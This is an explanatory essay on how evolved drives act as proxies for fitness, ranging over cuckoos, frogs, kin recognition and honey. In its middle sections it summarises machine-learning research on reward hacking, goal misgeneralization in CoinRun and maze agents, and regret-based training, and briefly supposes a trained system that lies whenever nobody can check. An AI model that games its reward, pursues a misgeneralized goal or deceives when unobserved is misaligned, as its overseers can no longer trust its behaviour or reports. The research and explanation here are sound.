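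In some Mexican fish of the family Goodeidae, the response does have a disadvantage. Males have a yellow band at the end of the tail that resembles a damselfly larva, and females of some species bite at it as though it were food. Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez (2005) found that in species where the band is more conspicuous, females try to eat it less often but still find it attractive in a mate. Selection in those species seems to have split a response that once served both feeding and mating.

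### Why hosts do not evolve perfect defences

Cuckoos have been deceiving other birds for a very long time, so they are part of the reed warbler's ancestral conditions, unlike roads. Selection has had many generations to stop warblers from feeding a chick that soon weighs several times as much as they do.

Hosts can defend themselves by throwing out any egg that looks odd, but their own eggs vary, so they will sometimes throw out one of their own. Suppose that an undisturbed nest produces four chicks and a cuckoo destroys them all. Suppose also that the defence saves three chicks on average in a nest with a cuckoo, but makes hosts throw out one of their own eggs in a tenth of the nests without one. If p is the proportion of nests with a cuckoo, the defence saves 3p chicks per nest and loses 0.1 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/31, or about 3.2 per cent. If cuckoos visit 2 per cent of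 nests, the defence saves 0.06 chicks per nest and loses 0.098, so hosts do better by accepting every egg. These numbers are invented, but biologists who study real hosts use the same reasoning. A host can make the defence more worthwhile by rejecting eggs only after it has seen a cuckoo nearby, when p is higher for its own nest.

Rejecting a cuckoo chick is even harder than rejecting a cuckoo egg. Arnon Lotem (1993) considered a host that learns what its young look like from the first brood it raises. This would work for eggs, because a clutch with a cuckoo egg still contains the host's own. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest by the time the host could learn from it. A host that raised a cuckoo first would learn that its young look like cuckoos and then reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Lotem argued that for such a species, learning this way does more harm than good. Some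 hosts do reject chicks. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about two fifths of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks that hatch in their nests.

Parents could also protect themselves by responding less to fast calling, but hungry warbler chicks call fast too. A pair that ignored the signal would underfeed its own young in every nest, while only a few pairs would avoid raising a cuckoo. Cuckoos evolve in response to their hosts, whereas a road surface does not become more like water when mayflies learn to avoid it. Whenever hosts get better at spotting a foreign egg, the cuckoos whose eggs match best leave the most young, which makes cuckoo eggs harder to spot.

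### When the animal does the searching

People breed sweeter fruit, refine sugar and draw cartoon animals with enormous eyes because they like the results, and processed food and pornography come from the same search for what people like. Mayflies, by contrast, do not make asphalt, and warblers do not rear cuckoos in order to hear them call. Because people make stimuli that mislead them, they are more likely to encounter them, and misfires do more harm. That likelihood increases with the strength of the preference, since people go on making whatever they like most, whereas a mayfly's chance of encountering asphalt depends on the roads around it.

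Suppose a drive responds only to x, some feature of a thing such as its sweetness, so that the proxy equals x. The true value also equals x up to 10, but beyond that it equals 20 − x, falling to 0 at 20 and −10 at 30. If only things between 0 and 10 exist, all equally common, the proxy is exactly right, and an animal that takes whatever it meets gains 5 on average. If things from 0 to 30 become equally common, the animal's average gain falls to about 1.7.

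Now let the animal compare several things and take the one with the highest x. The table gives the average true value it gets.

| Number of things compared | Range 0 to 10 | Range 0 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 9.1 | −7.3 |
| All of them | 10 | −10 |

Selection favoured the ability to search because more searching always helped in the old range. Once the range widens, more searching always hurts, although neither the drive nor the ability has changed.

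The example depends on the true value falling beyond 10. If it stayed level at 10, the animal that searched hardest would take 30, get 10, and lose nothing. So there is harm only if the extremes are bad, and that has to be established from evidence in each case.

Often one party searches for a stimulus and another enjoys it. A company that adjusts a snack until sales stop rising is searching for what appeals to other people's drives, much as selection adjusts a cuckoo's call. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, argues that software that learns to keep people watching or scrolling does the same. He illustrates this with a simulated creature on a grid whose squares satisfy needs such as safety and company. Each square has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the creature, and a rate at which it satisfies the need. In the "supportive" grid, more salient squares also satisfy needs faster.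 In the "adversarial" grid, Lehman adds squares that offer company with high salience but a low rate, to represent social media that holds attention without providing much companionship. He sets both quantities by hand, so the model illustrates how attraction and benefit can separate but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If schools earn money for test scores, for instance, teachers may drill pupils for the test, and the scores then become a worse measure of what the pupils know.

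Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that such cases share a mechanism, which they call proxy failure, with examples from neuroscience and ecology. Whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy for a goal, they argue, pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. Because hosts respond to begging calls, for example, a false call can benefit a cuckoo. The paper adds that the failure is often only partial. The warblers' proxy still works in most nests because other forces, such as the scarcity of cuckoos, limit the damage.

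Machine learning researchers have formalized this idea because they train systems on rewards that only approximate what they want. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues start with a "reference policy", an ordinary way of behaving before any optimization. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. "Reward hacking" occurs when a system optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the reference policy earned. In the sweetness example, the reference policy is to take whatever turns up between 0 and 10, which earns 5 on average. The proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward in that range, but an animal that optimizes it by searching all the way to 30 gets −10, which is reward hacking.

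Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If r is the correlation, and we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new behaviour's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's. A close correlation and a small difference guarantee a real improvement, but the guarantee vanishes as the difference grows.

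In the example, suppose that 1% of things lie between 10 and 30 and the rest lie between 0 and 10. The correlation is then about 0.73, so x still qualifies as a proxy. An animal that always picks something between 29 and 30 gains about 7.4 standard deviations on the proxy, but it departs so far from the reference (χ² is about 2,000) that the subtracted term is about 30. The formula then gives no guarantee, and the animal in fact loses almost 5 standard deviations of true value. If nothing above 10 occurs under the reference policy, χ² is infinite, and there is no guarantee even with a perfect correlation.

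Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing a system for moving into situations that the reference policy rarely visits. In tests on four tasks, including traffic control and training a language model on human ratings, they found that this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one, which compares only the system's actions with the reference policy's. A gull is limited in a similar way without any penalty, because it can choose only among the eggs that turn up.

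A proxy can also mislead badly when its average error is tiny. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where a system learns a reward from data and then optimizes it. They measure regret, which is how far the result falls short of the best possible outcome, as a share of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the example with one unusual thing in a hundred, the proxy's average error is 0.2, or 1 per cent of the range of true values. But the animal that takes 30 gets the worst possible result, so its regret is 100 per cent. If only one thing in a thousand is unusual, the error falls to 0.1 per cent but the regret is still 100 per cent.

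Fluri and colleagues prove that for data covering every situation, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But how small it must be depends on the data, and for any fixed error above zero there are realistic data that permit high regret. They find similar problems even when the system is penalized for departing from its earlier behaviour. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' result, because a weak penalty may not constrain the system, and a very strong one allows little improvement.

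Stimuli that a species makes for itself are also harder for selection to catch up with. A street lamp stays the same while moths evolve to fly to it less often. If people began to inherit a weaker taste for sugar and sales fell, manufacturers could change their recipes within months, whereas a human generation takes 20 to 30 years.

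## When two targets agree in every case selection has seen

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves past it. In a pond most such things are flies or other insects, so the habit feeds the frog, but an air-gun pellet can set it off too. For most of the frog's ancestors, "catch flies", "catch food" and "snap at small, dark, moving things" required the same movement at the same moment. I will assume for now that the three targets always coincided for those ancestors, although real proxies may never have matched fitness so neatly. Which of the three did selection give the frog?

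Philosophers have argued about this frog since the 1980s, because some of them hope to explain what a perception or thought is about by what evolution shaped it to do. Their debate also bears on whether selection could have produced an animal that aims at fitness when other aims worked equally well.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that natural selection cannot distinguish between two targets that always occur together. If all the black dots in a frog's world are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at dots snap equally often and eat equally well. Fodor contrasts selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. If the flowers that fetch the best prices also have the biggest roots, she still chose them for their price, because she had price in mind and may know nothing about roots. Selection has no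 intentions, so in Fodor's view nothing settles which of two such traits it selected for. He likewise argues that selection cannot distinguish between creatures that really care whether their children flourish and creatures that care only about spreading their genes.

Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that differences in causation can distinguish two traits that always occur together, which Fodor thinks only a mind can do. There is selection *of* a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that sifts marbles through round holes. In one batch, all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles reach the bottom, so there is selection of red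 marbles. But they fall through because they are round, and a round green marble would have fallen through too, so there is selection for roundness and none for redness.

Fodor accepts this verdict about the toy because the toy's structure settles it. Sober asks why the mechanisms that feed and kill wild animals should not settle such matters too. He adds that if Fodor's argument were right, biologists would be wrong whenever they infer selection for DDT resistance in farm pests. Sober seems right, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most philosophers in the debate accept the causal reading.

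The causal reading still doesn't give the frog a single target. Food helped ancestral frogs survive, but they got it by responding to dark specks, so that response was also a cause of their survival. The philosopher Karen Neander describes a similar chain in antelopes. A gene changes the shape of their haemoglobin, which increases the oxygen they take up. This lets them climb to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improves their health. Every step helped the gene spread, so there was selection for all of them.

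The marbles also show that we can infer little about the result of selection from what was selected for. Nothing in the toy selects for redness, yet every marble at the bottom is red. In the same way, selection for getting food could have produced, in every frog, a tongue that goes after pellets.

### Whether the frog makes a mistake

Fred Dretske raised the problem with a simpler organism. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which draw them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske was looking for a natural case of error, and this looks like one if the function of the tiny magnets is to guide the bacteria to safe sediment. But if their function is to follow the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, since the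 magnets took their ancestors to safe sediment only by following the field. Likewise, a goose that rolls in a plaster egg has failed at retrieving its own eggs but succeeded at retrieving large rounded objects.

Dretske's first solution was that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting a thing can represent it. If an animal could keep learning new signs of low oxygen, no fixed list of signs would describe what it was tracking, and low oxygen itself would be the best candidate. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, and the list is then complete. The solution would also mean that no inborn sense could be mistaken, which is hard to accept.

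Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses a signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her approach with a monkey's call, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave. In the frog, the user is the system that catches prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food" and that a frog snapping at a pellet has made a mistake. Critics reply that her method makes the signal's meaning too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog either, nor would a healthy one with a crow nearby, so by that method perhaps the signal should mean "uninfected food and no crow".

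Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to raise a different objection. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's account, the kimu's inner state means "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. Yet if someone put a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

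Neander's account reaches the verdict Pietroski wanted. She argues that selection can favour a sense organ only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrients. The frog therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Frogs can still make other mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to part of its brain, the thalamus, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

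The dispute remains open. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists attempts by more than a dozen philosophers to resolve it and finds that they have not satisfactorily answered some of the main objections. The philosophers do agree about what the frog will do. Dretske, Millikan and Neander all expect a healthy frog to snap at a passing pellet, but they differ over how to describe the mechanism that makes it snap.

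The generalization problem, by contrast, arises when the mechanisms themselves differ. Some kimu might like red, while others recognise snorf and fear them. As long as the hilltop is red and free of snorf every morning, both kinds do equally well, however we define "selection for". Selection could favour one kind over the other only after something like the flag had drawn the kimu that like red into the valley.

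### Training and the situations it covers

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, has made much the same point about machine learning. He finds it more accurate to think of training as requiring certain behaviour in certain situations than as optimizing a system for some goal. Several goals may meet that requirement yet recommend quite different actions in situations that never came up. What the system ends up with then depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner settle on one of several rules that fit its cases equally well. For example, if researchers train a system to answer truthfully on questions whose answers they know, they could get a truthful system or one that lies whenever nobody can check.

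Shah applies this to evolution too. An organism that tried to maximize its reproductive fitness and one that tried to maximize sex between fertile partners would, roughly speaking, both have done well in ancestral conditions, so there was no particular reason to expect one over the other. He adds that evolution actually produced animals that don't maximize anything very much, which agrees with Tooby and Cosmides's view that organisms execute adaptations.

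Shah also proposed the name "goal misgeneralization" for a trained system that stays competent in new situations while pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defined it and gave the first examples. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it earns more. Goal misgeneralization is hard to define because the definition must distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped working, and both earn little reward.

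Their definition compares two explanations of the path that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into a move and aims at nothing. For each explanation, they average over all the goals or all the rules that might apply:

p_agent(path) = Σ over goals R of [prior probability of R × probability of the path given R]

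p_device(path) = Σ over rules d of [prior probability of d × probability of the path given d]

An agent shows goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p_agent is on average greater than p_device for the paths it takes.

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues constructed paths on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from a goal-seeking agent. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route, it gave 0.07. The method needs a list of every goal the agent might have, which quickly becomes impractical outside small grids. In their larger experiments, the researchers instead watched what the agents did and tested guesses about their goals.

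### CoinRun and the mazes

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on about 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, against a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

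In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had been perfectly correlated. To see how much it would take to separate them, the researchers trained more agents on mixtures of levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it more. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see coins would miss the coin. Agents that had always found the coin at the end in training missed it slightly less often than that, so it may have attracted them slightly.

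An agent that had learned to "go to the end" might have learned either to run right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so running right was the better description. These agents also contain a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the rest of the training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The same training had therefore produced different proxies for the coin in two parts of the same agent.

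Another experiment shows inductive bias directly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Its training had not favoured colour or shape, so the preference for colour came from the design of the network and the way it learned.

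A proxy did not always have to match the reward perfectly to persist. In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it paid to pick up every key. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

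### How many separating cases are enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined how rare the levels that separate the proxy from the true goal can be before training fails. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. A level is "C-distinguishing" if at least one best way of pursuing the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and so is a larger share β of the levels met afterwards. The worrying cases have α close to 0 and β close to 1.

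Ordinary training tries to maximize the average score over the training levels, and in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training ends with an agent within ε of the best possible average. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, training may therefore end with this agent, whose average loss afterwards can exceed β × C. For example, if α is 1 per cent, ε is 0.02, β is 100 per cent and C is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within ε, and can lose more than 0.5 afterwards. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often, which depends on inductive bias.

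If ε is the largest loss of fitness that selection would leave uncorrected, the condition is much like the one for an effectively exact proxy. The mayflies' rare encounters with tar seeps are an example.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize regret, the shortfall from the best possible score on a level. A second process, the adversary, searches for the levels where regret is greatest. An agent that can see the whole level could have no regret anywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of 0 has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels the adversary can choose, including levels like those the agent meets later. An agent that ignored the cheese could not meet this standard, because the adversary would keep giving it levels where ignoring the cheese lowered its score the most.

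In experiments on small mazes, they compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, with methods that approximate the adversary. One method stores levels on which the agent has high regret and trains on those. Another, called ACCEL, also makes altered copies of these levels. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Maze and its proxy | Ordinary training learned the true goal from about | Regret-based training |
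|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner; proxy is the corner | 10% distinguishing levels | All methods succeeded at 1%, and some below that |
| Cheese usually on a dish; proxy is the dish | 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and chests; proxy is collecting keys | 10% | Mixed: depended on how well the method could measure regret |

The threshold evidently varies with the task, since 2 per cent was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun and the corner maze needed about five times as much. Regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, was also hard to measure. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the agent's best score so far on that level has to stand in for it. In the keys-and-chests maze, agents rarely got high scores on distinguishing levels by chance, so these estimates were poor, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary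 training. With exact best scores, ACCEL learned the true goal in all three mazes at every share above zero.

If no training level separates the proxy from the goal, an adversary that can only replay old levels cannot produce one that does. ACCEL could still succeed if its alterations could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. The method also requires a reward that is still correct on those unusual levels. The experiments used small networks in 15-by-15 mazes, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

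Natural selection is more like ordinary training than adversarial training, because animals meet situations only as often as those situations arise, and nobody searches for the ones that would expose a bad proxy. Cuckoos come closest to an adversary. They evolve in response to their hosts, so warblers face far more cases where the proxy and fitness diverge than they would by chance. But a cuckoo's success depends on what its own chick gains, so cuckoos create selection pressure only against host mistakes that benefit cuckoos.

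### Which of the fitting targets wins

One of two equally fit variants may end up far more common than the other, even though selection favors neither. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, start from the replicator equation, a simple model of selection in which each type's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its fitness. Bayes's rule for updating beliefs has the same form, in that a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its old probability times how well it predicted the evidence. Types correspond to hypotheses, and fitness to successful prediction.

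Two types with equal fitness in every generation therefore keep the same ratio, apart from the effects of chance in a finite population. If kimu that like red start out a thousand times as common as kimu that recognise snorf, they will still be a thousand times as common after any number of safe mornings. When two targets have agreed in every past case, selection's inductive bias between them is the starting mixture of types, which depends on what mutation produces from existing animals.

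That mixture can favour simple mechanisms even if complexity does not reduce fitness. Suppose half a population has a simple kind of brain that comes in 2 forms, and the other half has a complicated kind that comes in 100 forms, all equally common within their half. One form of each kind behaves perfectly in every situation the animals meet. The successful simple form starts at 25 per cent of the population and the successful complicated form at 0.5 per cent. As the other forms die out, that ratio of 50 to 1 remains, so the simple form ends up at about 98 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a different starting mixture could favour the complicated form.

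Rappeport and Nitzan simulated a richer version, in which each organism turns cues from its environment into traits. An organism's complexity is the number of adjustable parameters it uses for this, and the environment's complexity is the number of parameters in the best possible response. They ran selection for 1,000 generations on 2,000 organisms of each complexity, with random noise in fitness. In any one generation, the fittest individual usually belonged to the most complex group, but it was a different individual each time because its extra parameters fitted that generation's noise. Over the long run, the group whose complexity matched the environment's usually took over, because simpler organisms couldn't respond well enough and more complex ones kept fitting noise.

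Simple organisms did best early in each run, before selection had found the good variants among the complex ones. When the researchers changed the environment often enough, say every 50 generations, that early phase never ended, and organisms simpler than their environment stayed in the majority. If real selection works similarly, a lineage that has lived through many changes should tend to have simpler drives than would best suit its present surroundings. But the model is highly idealized. It has no mutation, so every variant exists from the start, and each new environment is unrelated to the last. When neural networks replaced simple linear responses, the organisms' complexity matched the environment's only roughly.

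In this model, "complexity" refers to the machinery that turns cues into responses, not to the length of a goal's description. Inclusive fitness is short to state, but a goose that aimed at it would need far more machinery than one that rolls large, speckled, rounded things into its nest. If a simplicity bias of this kind had determined which goose evolved in a world without plaster eggs, it would have been the second.

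## Were the proxies exact in ancestral conditions?

A frog that snaps at pellets is failing to generalize to new conditions only if small, dark, moving things really were food for nearly all of its ancestors. The same condition applies to every other drive. If kin recognition, hunger or generosity regularly misled animals before their environment changed, new conditions can't fully explain why these drives fail.

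How well a drive meets this condition depends on what "exact" means. A flawless proxy never misleads, and probably no animal has one. Every frog, for example, presumably catches a drifting seed now and then. An effectively exact proxy makes errors that are too rare or too mildly harmful for selection to remove. A best available proxy may mislead often and substantially reduce fitness, as long as no rival mechanism in the population does better. Reed warblers that feed cuckoo chicks probably have a proxy of this third kind.

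The generalization diagnosis requires the proxies to have been effectively exact in ancestral conditions. If errors that reduced fitness persisted there because no better mechanism arose, then selection was already acting on cases where the proxy and fitness diverged, and a shortage of such cases can't explain why the proxy persisted.

### How small a loss escapes selection

Genes can spread by luck, which biologists call genetic drift, as well as by selection. A gene whose bearers have slightly fewer children on average can still become universal if its few early bearers happen to have large families. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, Kimura, Ohta, King and Jukes showed that a harmful or helpful gene behaves as if it made no difference when its effect on fitness is smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population in which luck would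 matter as much as it does in the real one, and it is usually much lower than the number of living individuals.

*Molecular Population Genetics* also puts the border between drift and selection where N times the fitness difference equals 1. Another common convention puts it at a difference of 1/(2N), because each person carries two copies of most genes. Geneticists often use an N of about 10,000 for the human past, which puts the border at 0.0001 or 0.00005. At the lower figure, selection would hardly act on a drive that reduced the number of descendants people left by one in 20,000.

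If one bearer in a thousand meets a misleading input and loses 1 per cent of their fitness, the average loss is 0.00001, which is too small for selection to act on under either convention. If one in fifty meets it, the average loss is 0.0002, which is large enough under both.

The border isn't sharp, however. Suppose that a mutation removes the misfire and has no other effect, and that each copy of the gene adds the same advantage, s. Kimura showed that such a mutation is 4Ns/(1 − e^(−4Ns)) times as likely to become universal as one that doesn't affect fitness. The table gives this factor for N = 10,000 and a misfire that lowers fitness by 1 per cent.

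| Bearers who meet the input | Average loss (s) | Chance of spreading, compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1.2 times |
| 1 in 200 | 0.00005 | 2.3 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 4.1 times |
| 1 in 50 | 0.0002 | 8.0 times |

Even a misfire well above the border can last a long time. A neutral mutation in this population has one chance in 20,000 of spreading to everybody, so the mutation in the bottom row has about one chance in 2,500. On average, it would have to arise about 2,500 times before one copy spread to everybody. Some improvements may need a mutation that has never arisen.

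The border also varies between species. In a species with an N of a million, selection would act on a loss of 0.00001, because that is ten times 1/N. An insect's drives might therefore fit its past more closely than human drives fit ours. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* tests whether selection is more effective in species with a larger N, using a standard measure of how many slightly harmful mutations persist. Across all species, the measure had no significant relationship with N. The expected relationship appeared once the analysis allowed for whether a species reproduces sexually, and N and mode of reproduction together then accounted for about a quarter of the variation. So the theory has some support, but nobody could use a species' N to predict how good its drives are.

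### Growing up together

Kin recognition through shared childhood is one of the few proxies for which researchers have measured both the response and something close to the resulting loss of fitness. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised on kibbutzim. The abstract of his 1971 paper, copied in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no marriages within a childhood peer group. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, give his count as 14, but say that none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher expected about 4 per cent of marriages in small groups to be between peers, which would be about 110 couples if that rate applied to the whole sample.

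He concluded that the first six years are the sensitive period for the effect. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that this conclusion rests on the same 14 marriages, and that 12 of the couples had joined the same group only after the age of three. The data would fit a sensitive period of the first three years just as well.

Another anthropologist, Arthur Wolf, studied over 14,000 marriages in northern Taiwan, where some families adopted a young girl and raised her as the future wife of their son. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25 per cent more children than couples raised together, who divorced two and a half times as often. Fertility was lowest among wives who had been adopted youngest. Critics suggest that adoption may have distressed the girls, or that families treated them worse than the son. The couples raised together still had more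 than four children on average, so a shared childhood can't have eliminated desire between them.

If the Westermarck mechanism caused the whole difference, it reduced these couples' number of children by a fifth. The average loss across a population would stay below 0.0001 only if fewer than one person in 2,000 had a loss that large. Among foragers, though, someone who felt no attraction to an unrelated playmate could usually marry someone else, so the mistake would have reduced their number of children much less than it did in an arranged marriage.

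Shor and Simchai doubt that marriage records reveal desire. They interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim who had lived with the same peers from birth to at least age six. A third remembered strong attraction to one or more of these peers, and a fifth remembered moderate attraction. 43 per cent had been indifferent, and two women reported aversion. Only three people said they had had consensual sex with someone from their group. Half mentioned not wanting to harm the group as a reason for avoiding such relationships, and about a third mentioned disapproval of them. Shor and Simchai conclude that tight-knit groups and social pressure explain the avoidance better than an inborn aversion does.

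Their interviews are strong evidence against the claim that children raised together come to find each other repulsive, but weaker evidence against the claim that growing up together reduces attraction. An interviewee counted as attracted if they had wanted even one of their peers, and the average group contained about six of the opposite sex. Without a comparison group, such as people who met their classmates at twelve, we cannot tell whether 53 per cent is high or low. A drive that only reduced attraction could still have prevented most inbreeding.

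Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied actual siblings. They propose that the mind keeps an estimate of relatedness, a "kinship index", for each familiar person. This estimate seems to depend on two cues, having seen one's mother care for the other person as a newborn and the number of years spent living together. These cues predicted how much people helped a sibling and how strongly they objected to the idea of sex with one. UCSB, where Tooby and Cosmides worked, reported more than 600 participants. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, however, years of living with a sibling of the same sex affected people's reactions to stories of incest, but years with a sibling of the other sex did not show the same pattern. That paper had too little data to explain why.

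If people do use these cues, the cues would have misled ancestral children who grew up beside unrelated children, as some present-day foragers do. *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* describes the Hadza of northwestern Tanzania, who live in camps of 20 to 30 people, usually from two or three unrelated families. But the camps move every six to eight weeks, people come and go freely, and a person keeps only about a fifth of their campmates from one year to the next. Playmates change while siblings mostly stay, so years of shared residence would distinguish siblings from playmates well. On a kibbutz, by contrast, the same dozen or so peers typically stayed together until they were 18.

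Telling full siblings from half-siblings is harder. *Family ties* explains that humans and other primates identify kin mainly by association. A child can infer that a baby in its mother's care is a sibling, but not whether the two share a father. Biologists value help to a relative by multiplying the benefit by relatedness, which is a half for full siblings and a quarter for half-siblings. Suppose a girl can give up 1 per cent of her own fitness to raise her brother's by 3 per cent. Her inclusive fitness rises by 0.5 per cent (3/2 − 1) if he is her full brother, but falls by 0.25 per cent (3/4 − 1) if he is a half-brother.

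If one apparent full brother in ten is really a half-brother, the average loss from these mistakes is 0.00025, which is above the border. Yet a girl who can't tell the two apart should help every time, because her average gain is still 0.00425. With these invented figures, treating all brothers alike is the best available proxy but isn't effectively exact, even though nothing about the girl's surroundings is new.

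### Honey

Honey, which is about four fifths sugar, complicates the usual explanation that humans like sugar because sweet things were once scarce. *Oral health in transition* estimates that honey and bee larvae provide 11 to 15 per cent of the calories of Hadza who live in the bush, and *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations* puts honey alone at 15 per cent of the traditional diet. In a diet of 2,500 calories a day, 15 per cent is about 120 grams of honey, which has as much sugar as two or three cans of cola. The Mbuti of Central Africa may eat far more in season. According to *Extensive locomotor versatility across a global sample of hunter–gatherer societies*, researchers have documented that they sometimes get over 80 per cent of their calories by climbing for honey.

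If these foragers are any guide, intense sweetness was well within the ancestral range, so sweetness alone doesn't make a soft drink new. But people have to find honey in nests, often in trees and defended by bees, and it runs out before most people have had their fill. When supply is limited, a drive with no upper limit does no harm, so there was little selection for a limit. Supermarkets mainly reduced the effort of getting sweet food and made it available year-round, and they added mixtures, such as sugar in fat, that honey doesn't provide.

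*Dietary Transitions* reports that obesity and diabetes have remained rare among the Hadza, most of whom still hunt and gather and eat little ultra-processed food. This suggests that a strong taste for sweetness did little harm to weight or metabolism under those conditions, although the Hadza also walk a great deal and eat a lot of fibre. To measure the effect on fitness, researchers would need to know whether Hadza who ate less honey left more descendants, perhaps because they had fewer falls while collecting it from trees.

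### Errors that cost different amounts

Someone walking at dusk sees a curved shape on the path. Jumping back from a stick wastes a moment, while stepping on a snake may be fatal. If a bite reduces fitness a thousand times as much as a needless jump, jumping is the better choice whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,001. People who follow this rule will jump at hundreds of sticks for every snake they avoid, but they will leave more descendants than people who look carefully first.

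Psychologists call this error management. It applies when an animal must act on uncertain cues and may either act unnecessarily (a false positive) or fail to act when it needs to (a miss). With the same information, an animal can reduce its misses only by accepting more false positives. Selection should therefore favour a drive that produces more of whichever mistake harms fitness less. If a false positive reduces fitness by C and a miss reduces it by M, the best rule is to act when the probability that action is needed is above C/(C + M).

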